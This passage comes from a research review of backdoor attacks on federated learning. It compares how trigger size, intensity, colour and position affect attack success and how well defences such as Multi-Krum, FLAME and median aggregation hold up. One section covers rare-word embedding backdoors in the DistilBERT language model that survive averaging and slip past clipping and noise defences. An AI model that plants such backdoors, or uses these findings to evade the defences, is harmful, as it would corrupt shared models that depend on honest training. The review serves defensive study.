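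A result from outside federated learning gives some evidence that a trigger can be too large. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes an attack on a model that sorts images into groups without labels. A 50 × 50 pixel trigger cut the model's accuracy on triggered images from 89.0% to 73.3%, while a 60 × 60 trigger cut it only to 79.4%. The paper suggests that an oversized patch interferes with the image's content instead of acting as a compact shortcut. This is only a loose analogy because the attack aims to disrupt the grouping rather than produce a chosen label.

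### Tables

In tabular data, a trigger is a set of columns with unusual values. Xie and colleagues tested such triggers on about 1.8 million loan records with 91 columns, divided among 51 clients by US state. Three attackers each altered two columns, setting them slightly above the highest values in the data.

One experiment varied which columns the attackers altered but kept the number at six. After 20 rounds, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 85.72% when those columns had little influence on the clean model's decisions, but 0% when they were influential. Honest clients keep training the model to use the influential columns correctly, which probably erases the backdoor. The number of altered columns therefore doesn't predict the attack's strength well unless we also know how much the clean model relies on them.

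### Graphs

A graph neural network classifies data made of nodes and connections, such as molecules. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked federated versions of these networks in *More is Better (Mostly)*. Their trigger was a small random graph. To insert it, the attacker chose nodes at random and replaced the connections among them with the trigger's. They measured trigger size as the number of nodes in one attacker's piece of the trigger, divided by the average number of nodes per graph in the data set.

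Their size test used TRIANGLES, a synthetic data set with ten classes, and GraphSAGE, a common graph neural network. Two of the five clients were malicious, and they poisoned their data in every round without scaling. When the trigger size rose from 0.15 to 0.30, the ASR rose from 0.09 to 0.80. Random guessing among ten classes would give about 0.10, so the smaller trigger hardly worked.

In a graph of 20 nodes, the two trigger sizes correspond to 3 and 6 nodes. Three nodes have 3 possible connections among them and six have 15, so doubling the nodes gives the attacker five times as many connections to rewrite. This may partly explain the steep rise.

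Xu and colleagues also varied trigger density, the probability that any two trigger nodes are connected. In one test with a split trigger, raising the density from 0.50 to 0.80 increased the ASR from 30.10% to 47.96%. They note that the original graphs have an average density of about 0.16, so a trigger near that value is hard to tell from ordinary data. A denser trigger differs more from ordinary data, which makes it easier for the model to learn and should make it easier for an inspector to notice, although they did not test inspection. When one attacker used the complete trigger, density had no clear effect.

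Larger triggers did not noticeably reduce clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on centralised graph models, where clean accuracy fell as the trigger grew, and suggest that averaging with honest updates protects the main task. This is plausible, but they did not train the same model centrally to check it. *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026) suggests that averaging may not be necessary to preserve clean accuracy. It describes a non-federated attack on graph foundation models, which are pretrained for many graph tasks. As the trigger grew from 1 to 15 nodes, the ASR rose on two citation networks while clean accuracy varied by less than 5%.

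Trigger sizes also vary widely. *Bkd-FedGNN* (2023), a benchmark for federated graph backdoors, covers triggers of 3 to 9 nodes for node classification and 10% to 50% of the average graph size for graph classification. The attack in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) learns a separate trigger for each graph. One version sets only a threshold for the number of nodes, so its reported size is an average over many triggers.

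### Elements, poisoned examples and attackers

A larger trigger puts more altered elements in each poisoned example, and it also raises the total number of altered elements in the training data. An attacker can raise that total in other ways. Lian and colleagues therefore count the attackers, their updates, the poisoned examples, the weight of the malicious updates in the average and the total trigger pixels separately. The following made-up cases show why:

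| Case | Attackers | Poisoned images | Pixels per image | Total trigger pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small trigger | 1 | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Large trigger | 1 | 1,000 | 16 | 16,000 |
| Small trigger, more images | 1 | 4,000 | 4 | 16,000 |
| Four pieces, four attackers | 4 | 4,000 | 4 | 16,000 |

An ordinary size test compares a small trigger with a large one, which changes both the number of trigger pixels per image and the total across all poisoned images. To isolate the effect of pixels per image, an experiment would have to use the small trigger on more images to keep the total the same. Xie and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did not do this, because they changed only the trigger in their size tests.

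When varied separately, the number of poisoned examples had a different effect from trigger size. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, poisoning more of each batch of 64 examples first raised the attack success rate (ASR) and then lowered it, because the attackers were scaling up models that had become bad at the main task. When the attackers poisoned every example on MNIST, the global model gave the target label to every input, so its ASR was 100% but its clean accuracy was only about 10%. Xu and colleagues found that poisoning more graphs raised the ASR less than enlarging the trigger did, and that poisoning more graphs reduced clean accuracy when several attackers split the trigger. An attacker who poisons more examples may therefore risk a visible loss of accuracy, whereas the main risk of adding trigger elements is that the trigger becomes visible.

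More elements also cannot make up for having too few attackers. Xu and colleagues tested this, somewhat indirectly, with 100 clients. They built the complete trigger by combining the pieces of all the attackers in the split version, so a lone attacker's trigger grew as they increased the number of pieces. With GraphSAGE the results were:

| Number of pieces | ASR, one attacker with all pieces | ASR, one attacker per piece |
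| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7.64% | 6.89% |
| 10 | 2.85% | 8.80% |
| 15 | 2.87% | 10.93% |
| 20 | 5.53% | 20.49% |

A trigger with four times as many pieces did not help the lone attacker, probably because averaging over 100 clients diluted the update too much. The pieces may also have interfered with one another. Each had about a fifth as many nodes as an average graph, so 20 could not fit into one graph without overlapping. Adding attackers did raise the ASR with GraphSAGE, but with GCN, another graph neural network, the ASR stayed near 2% even with 20 attackers.

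### What the size tests measured about detection

According to the linear calculation, adding elements of the same magnitude should make the trigger more visible but the update less abnormal. To test this, researchers would have to record the length and direction of the malicious updates, or their acceptance rate, at each trigger size. In their tests of trigger size, Xie, Zhang, Liu, Xu and their colleagues report attack success and clean accuracy instead.

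Some of these studies tested detection, but with the trigger size fixed. Xie and colleagues measured the distance between malicious updates and the median update, but only for their default triggers. Xu and colleagues used a trigger size of 0.2 to test FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. The conference version of their paper also reported that a second defence, FLAME, failed against their attack, but they have since withdrawn that claim because of a mistake in their implementation.

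*Your Neighbors Know* (2026) proposes ARGUS, a defence for decentralised learning, and tests it against eight triggers in a network of 16 clients, two of them malicious. The ASR stayed low for all eight on both CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. On CIFAR-10, two triggers in the centre of the image had a higher ASR than the others, but ARGUS still had true-positive detection rates of 85.0% and 99.3% against them. The triggers differ in size, position and shape at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of size.

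Outside federated learning, *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives the ASR at each trigger size with and without defences. One defence removes connections between dissimilar nodes and also discards the labels of those nodes. On OGB-arxiv, a large citation network, the results were:

| Trigger nodes | ASR, no defence | ASR, with this defence | Reduction in percentage points |
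| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83.0% | 65.2% | 17.8 |
| 2 | 98.9% | 94.0% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 95.1% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 98.9% | 94.2% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 97.8% | 89.0% | 8.8 |

The defence worked best against the smallest trigger, which was also the weakest without a defence. The defence then became somewhat more effective again at five nodes. This is consistent with a trade-off between strength and detectability, but one data point is weak evidence.

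A large trigger can be hard for a program to remove. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) compares four defences that work on the inputs of centrally trained models. Against 7 × 7 pixel triggers, which cover about 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, the best defence left an average attack success rate of 1.07% and the worst left 63.93%.

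## What happens when the trigger's magnitude is limited?

Limiting a trigger's magnitude weakens the attack, which stops working below a level that differs greatly between data sets. The effect of magnitude on the update has been tested directly, unlike the effect of the number of elements. On CIFAR-10, fainter training triggers produced more abnormal updates, as the linear calculation predicts.

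### Limits on the norm

Qiao and colleagues tested different limits on the trigger's $L_2$ norm. In their attack, FTA, a small neural network generates a separate trigger for each image, and the attacker scales down any trigger whose norm exceeds the limit. As they tightened the limit, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and FEMNIST dropped sharply to nearly 0%. They suggest that a very small trigger makes up too little of the input for the global model to learn it.

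With the trigger's $L_2$ norm limited to 2, the triggers were hard to see on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet but still visible on the two greyscale data sets, FEMNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the single colour channel. Arithmetic supports this explanation, because the same limit allows a larger, more visible change to each value when an image has fewer values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the trigger spreads its change evenly, a norm of 2 changes each value by about 18 levels out of 255 in a Fashion-MNIST image (784 values), 9 in a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and 5 in a Tiny ImageNet image (12,288 values).

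A limit on the largest change to any pixel, the $L_\infty$ norm, has a similar effect. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao et al., 2025) tested triggers that cover the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a small limit gave a low ASR, a limit of 16 levels out of 255 gave about 90%, and larger limits gave close to 100%. Clean accuracy fell as the limit rose, so Hao and colleagues chose 16.

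However, these triggers can work without a backdoor. The attackers optimise them against the global model, and the same triggers had an average ASR of 77% on an unpoisoned model. Much of the ASR in this sweep may therefore come from weaknesses the model already had, which makes it weaker evidence of how strong a trigger must be for a model to learn it.

Experiments outside federated learning also suggest a threshold. *A4O* (2025) reduced the magnitude of three kinds of trigger and found that the ASR declined, then dropped sharply once the trigger became too small. In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (2020), the drop was steep enough to resemble a phase transition. That paper also tested a detector based on how a trained model responds to noise. The detector's score fell in the same way, so weakening the trigger hid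 the backdoor from it only when the backdoor no longer worked.

### The same intensity in training and at test time

Shokri Kalisa's thesis has the most detailed federated experiments on trigger magnitude. In each round the server averaged ten updates, one of them from the attacker, who poisoned data but did not scale the update. The client data were IID in the main experiments. The usual trigger was SIG, a pattern of stripes across the whole image whose brightness follows a sine wave. The attacker adds the stripes to the image, so their intensity is the maximum change to any pixel.

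When the training and test intensities were equal, the ASR eventually reached approximately these values:

| Intensity | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| 60 | 100% | just under 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 20 | 90–95% | 95% | 35% | 100% |
| 10 | below 50% | 80% | 8% | 100% |

Cutting the trigger's intensity tenfold made almost no difference on Tiny ImageNet, where the attack success rate (ASR) only rose slightly more slowly, but it nearly eliminated the attack on CIFAR-100. Fainter triggers also took longer to learn on the other data sets. On CIFAR-10, the ASR at intensities of 10 and 20 stayed low for about 20 rounds before it rose.

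Shokri Kalisa attributes the differences between data sets to image resolution, the model and the number of examples per class. A Tiny ImageNet image has four times as many pixels as a CIFAR-100 image, so stripes of the same intensity have twice the $L_2$ norm. But this difference in norm can't be the whole explanation, because the ASR was about 100% for stripes of intensity 10 on Tiny ImageNet and about 35% for stripes of intensity 20 on CIFAR-100, which have the same $L_2$ norm.

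How well the global model has learned the main task may matter too. Qiao and colleagues also trained the same type of model from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, and it reached only about 25% clean accuracy after 100 rounds. If the global model in the thesis was similarly undertrained, the backdoor may have had little competition from the features of the real classes. This is a guess, since the training settings also differed between data sets.

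### Why a faint test trigger fails after strong training

An attacker would ideally train on a strong trigger, which the server never sees and which should need only a modest change to the model, and then use a faint one that nobody notices. But this combination generally failed in Shokri Kalisa's experiments, while the reverse often worked:

| Training intensity | Test intensity | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
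| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 20 | 90–95% | 95% | 35% |
| 20 | 100 | 100% | 100% | about 50% |

On CIFAR-10, a test trigger of intensity 20 worked 95% of the time if the attacker had trained at the same intensity, but never if the attacker had trained at 100. Smaller drops in intensity between training and testing lowered the success rate less on some data sets. After training at 100 and testing at 60, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and about 40% of the time on CIFAR-100. Tiny ImageNet was again the least sensitive.

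A simple threshold explains the asymmetry. Suppose part of the network measures the strength of the trigger's pattern, and clean images score 0 while poisoned training images score 100. Training only has to separate the two groups, and a threshold of 50 does this perfectly. A test image that scores 20 then counts as clean. If the poisoned training images score 20 instead, the threshold must lie between 0 and 20, so a test image that scores 100 is far above it.

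Shokri Kalisa's similar explanation is that a few neurons learn to respond to the weak trigger, and a stronger trigger raises their activations further. To check this, the thesis compares activations in the last layer of a CIFAR-10 model for 256 triggered images. When the attacker trained at intensity 10 and tested at 80, a small group of activations was separate from the rest, with values of 40 to 60. When the attacker trained at 80 and tested at 10, nearly all the activations were between −10 and 20. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the test intensity also differed eightfold. Keeping the test intensity at 80 and varying only the training intensity would be more informative.

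Testing with a strong trigger also shows whether a model failed to learn a faint one or learned it but responded too weakly. On Fashion-MNIST, a model trained with a trigger of intensity 10 had an ASR below 50% when tested at 10 but 100% when tested at 100, so it had learned the pattern. On CIFAR-100, training at 10 produced no effective backdoor even when the model was tested at 100, apparently because it had learned very little of the pattern, as the theory of Flynn and colleagues predicts for very faint training triggers.

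The asymmetry also matters when the trigger is a physical object. Shokri Kalisa points out that fog, dust or dim light can make a trigger fainter than it was in training, which could disable the backdoor. Other differences in appearance can have a similar effect. In centralised training, *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) changed the pixel values of a small square trigger at test time and found that the attack's success was sensitive to how the square differed from the training trigger.

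Using a stronger trigger at test time than in training also raised the ASR modestly compared with equal intensities, from about 90% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 93% to 98% on CIFAR-100. The backdoor also lasted longer on Fashion-MNIST, where Shokri Kalisa attacked for 50 rounds and then let only honest clients train. The ASR fell below 50% after 125 rounds with equal intensities and after 173 with the stronger test trigger. This is plausible because a stronger trigger starts further above the threshold, so honest training has more to undo. But only Fashion-MNIST gave a usable persistence result. The backdoor on CIFAR-10 hadn't faded by the time the experiment had to end, and the other two data sets would have taken too long.

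### Do fainter triggers make the update more abnormal?

For a faint trigger to work at test time, the attacker usually has to train on a faint trigger too. The linear calculation predicts that this requires a larger change to the weights. Shokri Kalisa tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 by comparing the average malicious update with the average honest one at several intensities of the training trigger.

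The comparison used two distances. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two updates, so it depends on their directions and ignores their lengths. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, which depends on both. For each measure, the thesis reports how much the score for malicious updates exceeded the score for honest ones:

| Training intensity | Cosine gap after round 30 | Peak Euclidean gap |
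| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | about 0.03 | 2.0 |
| 3 | about 0.08 | 3.3 |

Both gaps widened as the trigger became fainter, which supports the predicted trade-off. Under the linear formula, cutting the intensity to a fifth should make the smallest sufficient weight change five times as large, but the Euclidean gap grew by only 65%. The two increases need not match, because the gap compares whole updates, which also include the effects of ordinary training, and because the model may only partly learn a very faint trigger.

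Shokri Kalisa suggests a different mechanism from the linear one. If the trigger is too weak to learn easily, the model can reduce its training error by associating the ordinary features of the poisoned images with the target label. The resulting update conflicts with what the model learns about those features from honest clients, so its direction is more unusual.

The Euclidean gap peaked around round 25 and then shrank to roughly zero, while the cosine gap remained. In this experiment, a server that checked only Euclidean distance might have noticed the attacker early on but not later, whereas one that checked direction would have had a signal throughout.

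The result is still limited evidence of detectability. An intensity of 3 is well below 10, the lowest intensity that Shokri Kalisa found workable for this trigger on CIFAR-10, so the most abnormal updates may have come from an attack that hardly worked. A fairer test would compare intensities at the same ASR. The figures are also gaps between averages, so they don't show how often a malicious update would fall outside the range of honest updates. With non-IID data that range would be wider, and Shokri Kalisa expects defences that group similar updates to lose much of their advantage.

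### Success under five defences

Shokri Kalisa also compared training and test triggers of equal intensity with a stronger test trigger while the server used one of five defences. Norm clipping limited the length of each update to the average length of the updates received in that round. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to the others. FLAME rejects updates with unusual directions, clips the rest and adds noise. The geometric median replaces the average with a central point that outliers move much less. SparseFed clips the updates and applies only the largest entries of their average.

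In the table, an arrow shows the change in ASR from equal intensities to a stronger test trigger. All values are approximate.

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm clipping | 54% → 60% | just over 60% → 70–80% |
| Multi-Krum | 5 points higher | 15–20 points higher |
| FLAME | slightly higher | no clear difference, both near 100% |
| Geometric median | no clear difference | slightly higher but unstable |
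| SparseFed | 60% → 80% | 95% → 100% |

These gains don't mean the stronger test trigger helped the attacker get past the server. The attacker applies it after training, when the server has already accepted or rejected every update. Shokri Kalisa likewise writes that, against Multi-Krum, the method doesn't make malicious updates less conspicuous but makes any backdoor that gets through respond more strongly. The experiments measured ASR rather than the acceptance rate, so they can't show whether training on a fainter trigger led the defences to reject more updates.

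Some of the defences reduced the ASR without eliminating it. A stronger test trigger partly restored it, but also made the input more visible. A defence can therefore be useful even when the final ASR is high, if it forces the attacker to use a trigger that someone might notice.

### What the visibility scores measure

Of the three visibility scores in Shokri Kalisa's thesis, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest possible pixel value with the typical change:

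$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixel values in the two images. A higher PSNR means a less visible change. For stripes of intensity 10, the mean squared change is $10^2/2 = 50$, so the PSNR should be about 31.1 decibels, and the thesis reports 31.00.

For images of a fixed size and brightness scale, PSNR depends only on the $L_2$ norm, and halving the norm always adds about 6 decibels. Reporting both measures therefore gives no more information than reporting one.

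The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how similar small regions of the two images are in average brightness, contrast and the placement of light and dark areas, with a score of 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the internal responses to the two images of a neural network trained on many other pictures. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means a more visible change.

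For the SIG trigger, a search that balanced clean accuracy, ASR and visibility chose an intensity of 14 on Fashion-MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The table compares these with the thesis's baseline intensity of 100:

| Data set | Intensity | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 13.56 | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14 | 30.55 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 11.99 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
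| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 31.00 | 0.942 | 0.018 |

The fainter stripes are much less visible. Shokri Kalisa describes them as the faintest that still preserve the backdoor's performance, but on CIFAR-10 the ASR was only about 80% when the training and test triggers both had intensity 10. The attacker can raise the ASR with a stronger test trigger, but that trigger would be more visible than the one scored at intensity 10. The thesis also scored square triggers, but some of the values in its text differ from those in its tables.

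All three scores penalised large triggers more than small ones, and Shokri Kalisa found the bias especially strong in SSIM and LPIPS. One likely reason is that the scores average over the whole image, so a small patch leaves most of the image with a perfect score. For example, brightening a 5 × 5 square on a CIFAR-10 image by 45 levels gives a PSNR of about 31, the same as stripes of intensity 10. A person might easily spot the square because the change is concentrated and has sharp edges.

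Qiao and colleagues' results have the same problem. On Tiny ImageNet, their full-image triggers had an SSIM of 0.988, barely above the 0.985 of an ordinary square patch, even though they note that such a patch can make an image look unnatural. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, at 0.998 for their triggers and 0.961 for the patch. Their triggers scored better on LPIPS on both data sets.

These scores are most useful for comparing different strengths of the same trigger. They are less reliable for comparing a patch with a full-image pattern, and none of them measures how likely a person is to notice the trigger. Shokri Kalisa suggests either designing a score for triggers or asking people directly, although their judgements would vary.

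### Trigger colour and contrast

Triggers with the same shape and position can also differ in colour. *Color Matters*, a June 2026 study, tested black and white masks and sunglasses as triggers in photographs of celebrities. The model classified hair as black, blond, brown or grey, and the attackers tried to make it mistake black hair for blond or blond hair for black. Two of the ten clients were malicious. An image-editing model added the accessories, using the same original photographs for both colours.

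| Accessory | True hair → target | Black, no defence | White, no defence | Black, Multi-Krum | White, Multi-Krum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask | Black → blond | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Mask | Blond → black | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses | Black → blond | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Sunglasses | Blond → black | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

A white mask worked better when the target was blond, and a black mask worked better when the target was black. Without a defence, the better colour raised the ASR by 3.6 to 8.6 percentage points. Clean accuracy stayed between about 86.5% and 89%. The pattern was the same under Multi-Krum, but the ASR of the black mask with a blond target is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

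The Multi-Krum columns don't isolate the effect of the defence, because the attackers also switched to the training method from *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), which keeps malicious updates close to the global model. The study reports no distances between updates, so it doesn't show whether the more effective colour also made the malicious updates less abnormal.

The norm alone explains these results poorly. On a given face, the same mask, black or white, changes the pixels more whatever the target label is. If a larger change always made a better trigger, the same colour should work better for both targets, unless skin tone differed a lot between the black-haired and blond people. Contrast between the accessory and the face doesn't depend on the target either, so it has the same weakness as an explanation.

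*Color Matters* concludes that a trigger works better when its colour resembles the target class. This agrees with the linear calculation, in which a trigger needs a smaller weight change if it already raises the clean model's score for the target. In line with the theory, Flynn and colleagues found in a centralised experiment on two CIFAR-10 classes that a trigger of fixed training strength worked best in directions along which the images varied little.

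But the colour study doesn't rule out contrast with the person's original hair as an explanation for the result. A white accessory resembles the blond target and also contrasts with the original black hair, and a black accessory on a blond person does both too. An experiment could separate the two explanations by starting with brown-haired people and using blond and black as targets. The original hair colour would then stay the same, so any change in which trigger colour works better would have to come from the target.

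## Do findings from centralised training carry over?

Most findings from centralised training hold in federated learning, but the effects differ in size. A trigger that works almost perfectly in the attacker's own copy of the model can fail once the server averages that copy with others. Yoo and Kwak (2022) studied this for text in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*. They varied the number of trigger words, their positions and the size of their embeddings, and measured the attack before and after averaging.

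### How a rare word carries a backdoor

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding vector in a large table. Training adjusts the table along with the rest of the model, but a training example provides information only about the embeddings of the tokens it contains.

Suppose the trigger is a two-letter string that almost never occurs in ordinary text, and the attacker changes only its embedding. Ordinary sentences don't use that embedding, so clean accuracy stays the same. When a sentence does contain the string, the altered embedding can push the model towards the target label whatever the other words are. *Dim-Krum* (2022), a defence for federated text models, also considers neutral sentences and grammatical patterns as triggers.

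Using a rare trigger word also protects the backdoor from other clients' updates. Honest clients hardly ever train on the word, so their updates to its embedding are almost zero. With ten equally weighted clients, averaging shrinks the attacker's change to a tenth, but the other clients' updates do little to reverse it.

The server's optimiser may undo much of this dilution. Yoo and Kwak's server used a momentum of 0.9 for text classification, so each round it also repeated 90% of its previous step. If nothing offset these repeats, the embedding would move 10% of the intended distance in the first round, 19% by the second, 65% by the tenth and eventually almost 100%. With plain averaging, it would stay at 10% until the attacker took part again.

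However, the rest of the model keeps changing, so an embedding that works with the current model may not work in later rounds. Yoo and Kwak address this with gradient ensembling, which trains the embedding against several global models that the attacker received in earlier rounds, so that it works with a wider range of weights.

They tested the attack on DistilBERT, a small language model, with 100 clients and ten per round. One task sorted posts from 20 Newsgroups into 20 topics, and the other classified film reviews in SST-2 as positive or negative. The attacker took part in about five rounds on each task, out of 50 and 100 respectively. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in the final round, where a smaller α means more skewed client data:

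| Data set | α | Rare word alone | With gradient ensembling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1 | 91.3% | 98.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5 | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 10 | 77.2% | 86.9% |
| SST-2 | 5 | 92.8% | 98.2% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 98.2% | 99.1% |

On SST-2, the attack success rate exceeded 90% even with 0.1% of clients malicious. That share of 100 clients is less than one client, so Yoo and Kwak simulated it by spacing out the attacker's appearances to about two in a run of 200 rounds. Text generation was harder to attack. They needed 3% to 5% of clients to be malicious to make a headline-writing model reproduce a chosen fake headline, which it did word for word 63% to 85% of the time.

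### The same trigger before and after averaging

Yoo and Kwak compared federated with centralised learning using a different measure for each. The federated measure is the share of rounds in which the global model's attack success rate (ASR) exceeds a threshold, for thresholds from 50% to 90%. The "centralised" measure is the ASR of the attacker's local model just before the attacker sends its update.

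| What they varied | Settings | Local model, before averaging | Global model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of trigger words | 1, 2 or 3 | Near 100% throughout | More words worked better |
| Range of positions | From the first 15 tokens to the first 255, or one fixed place | Near 100% throughout | One fixed place near the start worked best |
| Limit on the embedding's norm | With or without, one trigger word | Near 100% both ways | The limit helped |

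These results are averages over three random seeds and appear only in a plot. The norm limit has a modest effect in absolute terms, since even with it the attack success rate exceeded 50% in fewer than half of the rounds.

The comparison with the local model isolates what happens to a backdoor after the attacker submits the model, including averaging and the honest rounds that follow. The local model isn't a centralised baseline, because it starts from a global model that many clients trained, and the attacker then trains it on one client's data. A centralised run would mix poisoned and clean examples from all clients throughout training.

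The local results are also nearly 100% in every setting, so an extra trigger word could hardly raise the score, even if it made the backdoor much more robust. Yoo and Kwak conclude that federated learning "benefits more from stronger backdoor strategy" than centralised learning. Their measurements support this, but a centralised attack with fewer poisoned examples might show the same benefit.

### Why would extra words help?

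Yoo and Kwak say that extra words work by helping the backdoor withstand averaging. This doesn't necessarily follow from the linear calculation. Suppose the attacker must raise the target's score by 6 and stops training there. Whether one word contributes all 6 or three words contribute 2 each, averaging over ten clients leaves 0.6.

Extra words help in this calculation only if they move inputs further past the decision boundary of the attacker's local model. This could happen if each word has limited influence or if the attacker trains for longer than necessary. Local ASR cannot measure this effect because it counts an input just past the boundary the same as one far past it. The model's average score for the target label would be more informative.

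Position may also account for part of the effect. If each word lands at random among the first 30 tokens, a single trigger word is on average about 15 tokens in, while the earliest of three is only about 7 or 8 tokens in. Triggers near the start worked best, so three words may help partly because at least one is more likely to land there. An experiment could separate the effects of number and position by placing one, two or three words at fixed positions.

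### Does position matter only in federated training?

When Yoo and Kwak moved the trigger further from the start of the text, the attack success rate fell even in the attacker's local model. DistilBERT classifies a text from the vector of a special marker at its beginning, and they suggest that it is harder to train the trigger's embedding to influence that marker when the trigger is further away.

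Trigger position also matters in full centralised training runs. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) poisoned 5% of one class in SST-2 without changing any labels, a weaker attack whose success rate has room to vary. The trigger worked best at the start or end of the text, where it is also easier to notice. Training with the trigger in random positions gave a lower ASR and transferred less well to other positions. The effect of position is therefore not specific to federated learning, though a poor position may weaken the attack more when updates are averaged.

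Federated attackers can also choose where to place the trigger in each text. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) ranks positions by how much the model's prediction depends on the token there, and reports that the choice greatly affects the ASR. In their federated text benchmark, Dao and colleagues always put the trigger sentence at the start of a tweet or the end of a sequence. Results from these favourable positions may overstate how well the same trigger would work in the middle of a text.

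### Why would a smaller embedding help?

The effect of the norm limit is the hardest to explain. Yoo and Kwak found that limiting the embedding's norm strengthened the attack, which they called surprising. Averaging leaves only a tenth of the attacker's change, so a larger change should survive better and the limit should weaken the attack.

They say the limit helps the backdoor task converge. If they mean the attacker's own training, this doesn't fit their results, because local ASR was near 100% with or without the limit. If they mean the global model, they restate the finding without explaining it.

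A more promising explanation is that the limit improves the embedding's direction. Without a limit, the attacker can reach a high local ASR by making the vector longer in a direction that happens to suit the local model. Limiting the length means training has to find a direction the model responds to strongly, and this direction may keep working as the other layers change. Gradient ensembling helps for a similar reason. To test this explanation, researchers could insert limited and unlimited embeddings of equal length into later global models and compare the ASR. They would also need more than three seeds to confirm the original finding.

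If this result holds up, it is an exception to the trade-off between strength and detectability, because Yoo and Kwak treat a smaller norm as harder for defences to detect. But they didn't measure whether any defence admitted more updates when the attacker used the limit.

### Defences against the rare-word attack

The rare-word attack got past defences that treat an update as a whole. Clean accuracy was statistically the same with and without the attack, so testing each client's model on clean data would not reveal the attacker. Clipping whole updates reduced the ASR only mildly when the bound was strict enough to be useful but loose enough to preserve clean accuracy. Adding random noise to the updates reduced the ASR even less. It was still about 75% at a noise level that noticeably harmed the main task.

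One reason may be that the attack changes very few weights. An embedding in DistilBERT has 768 values, while the whole model has about 66 million. The attacker also trains normally on clean data, so most of the update resembles one from an honest client.

The coordinate-wise median worked much better. For each weight, the server takes the middle value of the clients' updates instead of the average. If nine honest clients send 0 for a value in the trigger's embedding and the attacker sends 5, the average is 0.5 but the median is 0. The trigger's rarity, which protects the backdoor during averaging, therefore makes it easy for the median to remove. The attack became noticeably effective only when nearly 20% of clients were malicious, but the median made training four to five times slower.

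Multi-Krum also stopped the attack when fewer than 10% of clients were malicious, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 7 percentage points and made training 1.8 times slower. Both defences require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation would prevent.

### Centralised results for faint image triggers

Centralised image experiments show how faint a trigger can be when no averaging dilutes it. Xiang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 50,000 clean images and 1,000 poisoned ones, in which they labelled cars as trucks. They compared a chessboard pattern over the whole image with changes to four random pixels, one colour channel each:

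| Trigger | $L_2$ norm | Typical change to an altered value, out of 255 | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chessboard | 0.2 | 1.3 | 95.9% |
| Four pixels | 0.6 | 77 | 99.3% |

The ASR of the chessboard trigger rose steadily with its norm. The ASR of the four-pixel trigger was erratic at low norms, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that some of the random pixels were in noisy parts of the images, where the model could not easily learn the change. The four-pixel trigger needed a larger norm to be reliable here, although the linear calculation treats triggers of equal $L_2$ norm as equally easy to learn.

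The closest federated result needed a much stronger trigger. In Shokri Kalisa's experiments on CIFAR-10, stripes of intensity 10 had an ASR of about 80%. The stripes' $L_2$ norm on the same scale is about 1.5, more than seven times that of the chessboard. Federation may explain some of this gap, but the experiments also differ in pattern, model and target. Cars and trucks look alike, so making a model classify one as the other probably takes a weaker trigger than making it classify every class as one target.

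The faint triggers used in centralised training still left traces in the model. For each trigger, Xiang and colleagues' trigger inversion method correctly identified 23 of 25 backdoored models, and it raised no false alarms on 25 clean models. In federated learning, a server could run the same test on the global model even under secure aggregation, but it would need clean labelled images from every class.

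Gao and colleagues limited both the number of pixels and the change to each. On CIFAR-10 they allowed 100 of the 1,024 pixels to change by at most 8 levels out of 255, and poisoned 1% of the training images:

| How they chose the trigger | ASR on CIFAR-10 | ASR on VGGFace2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pixels, random changes | 2.87% | 1.74% |
| Random pixels, optimised changes | 88.49% | 27.79% |
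| Optimised pixels, optimised changes | 97.60% | 96.21% |

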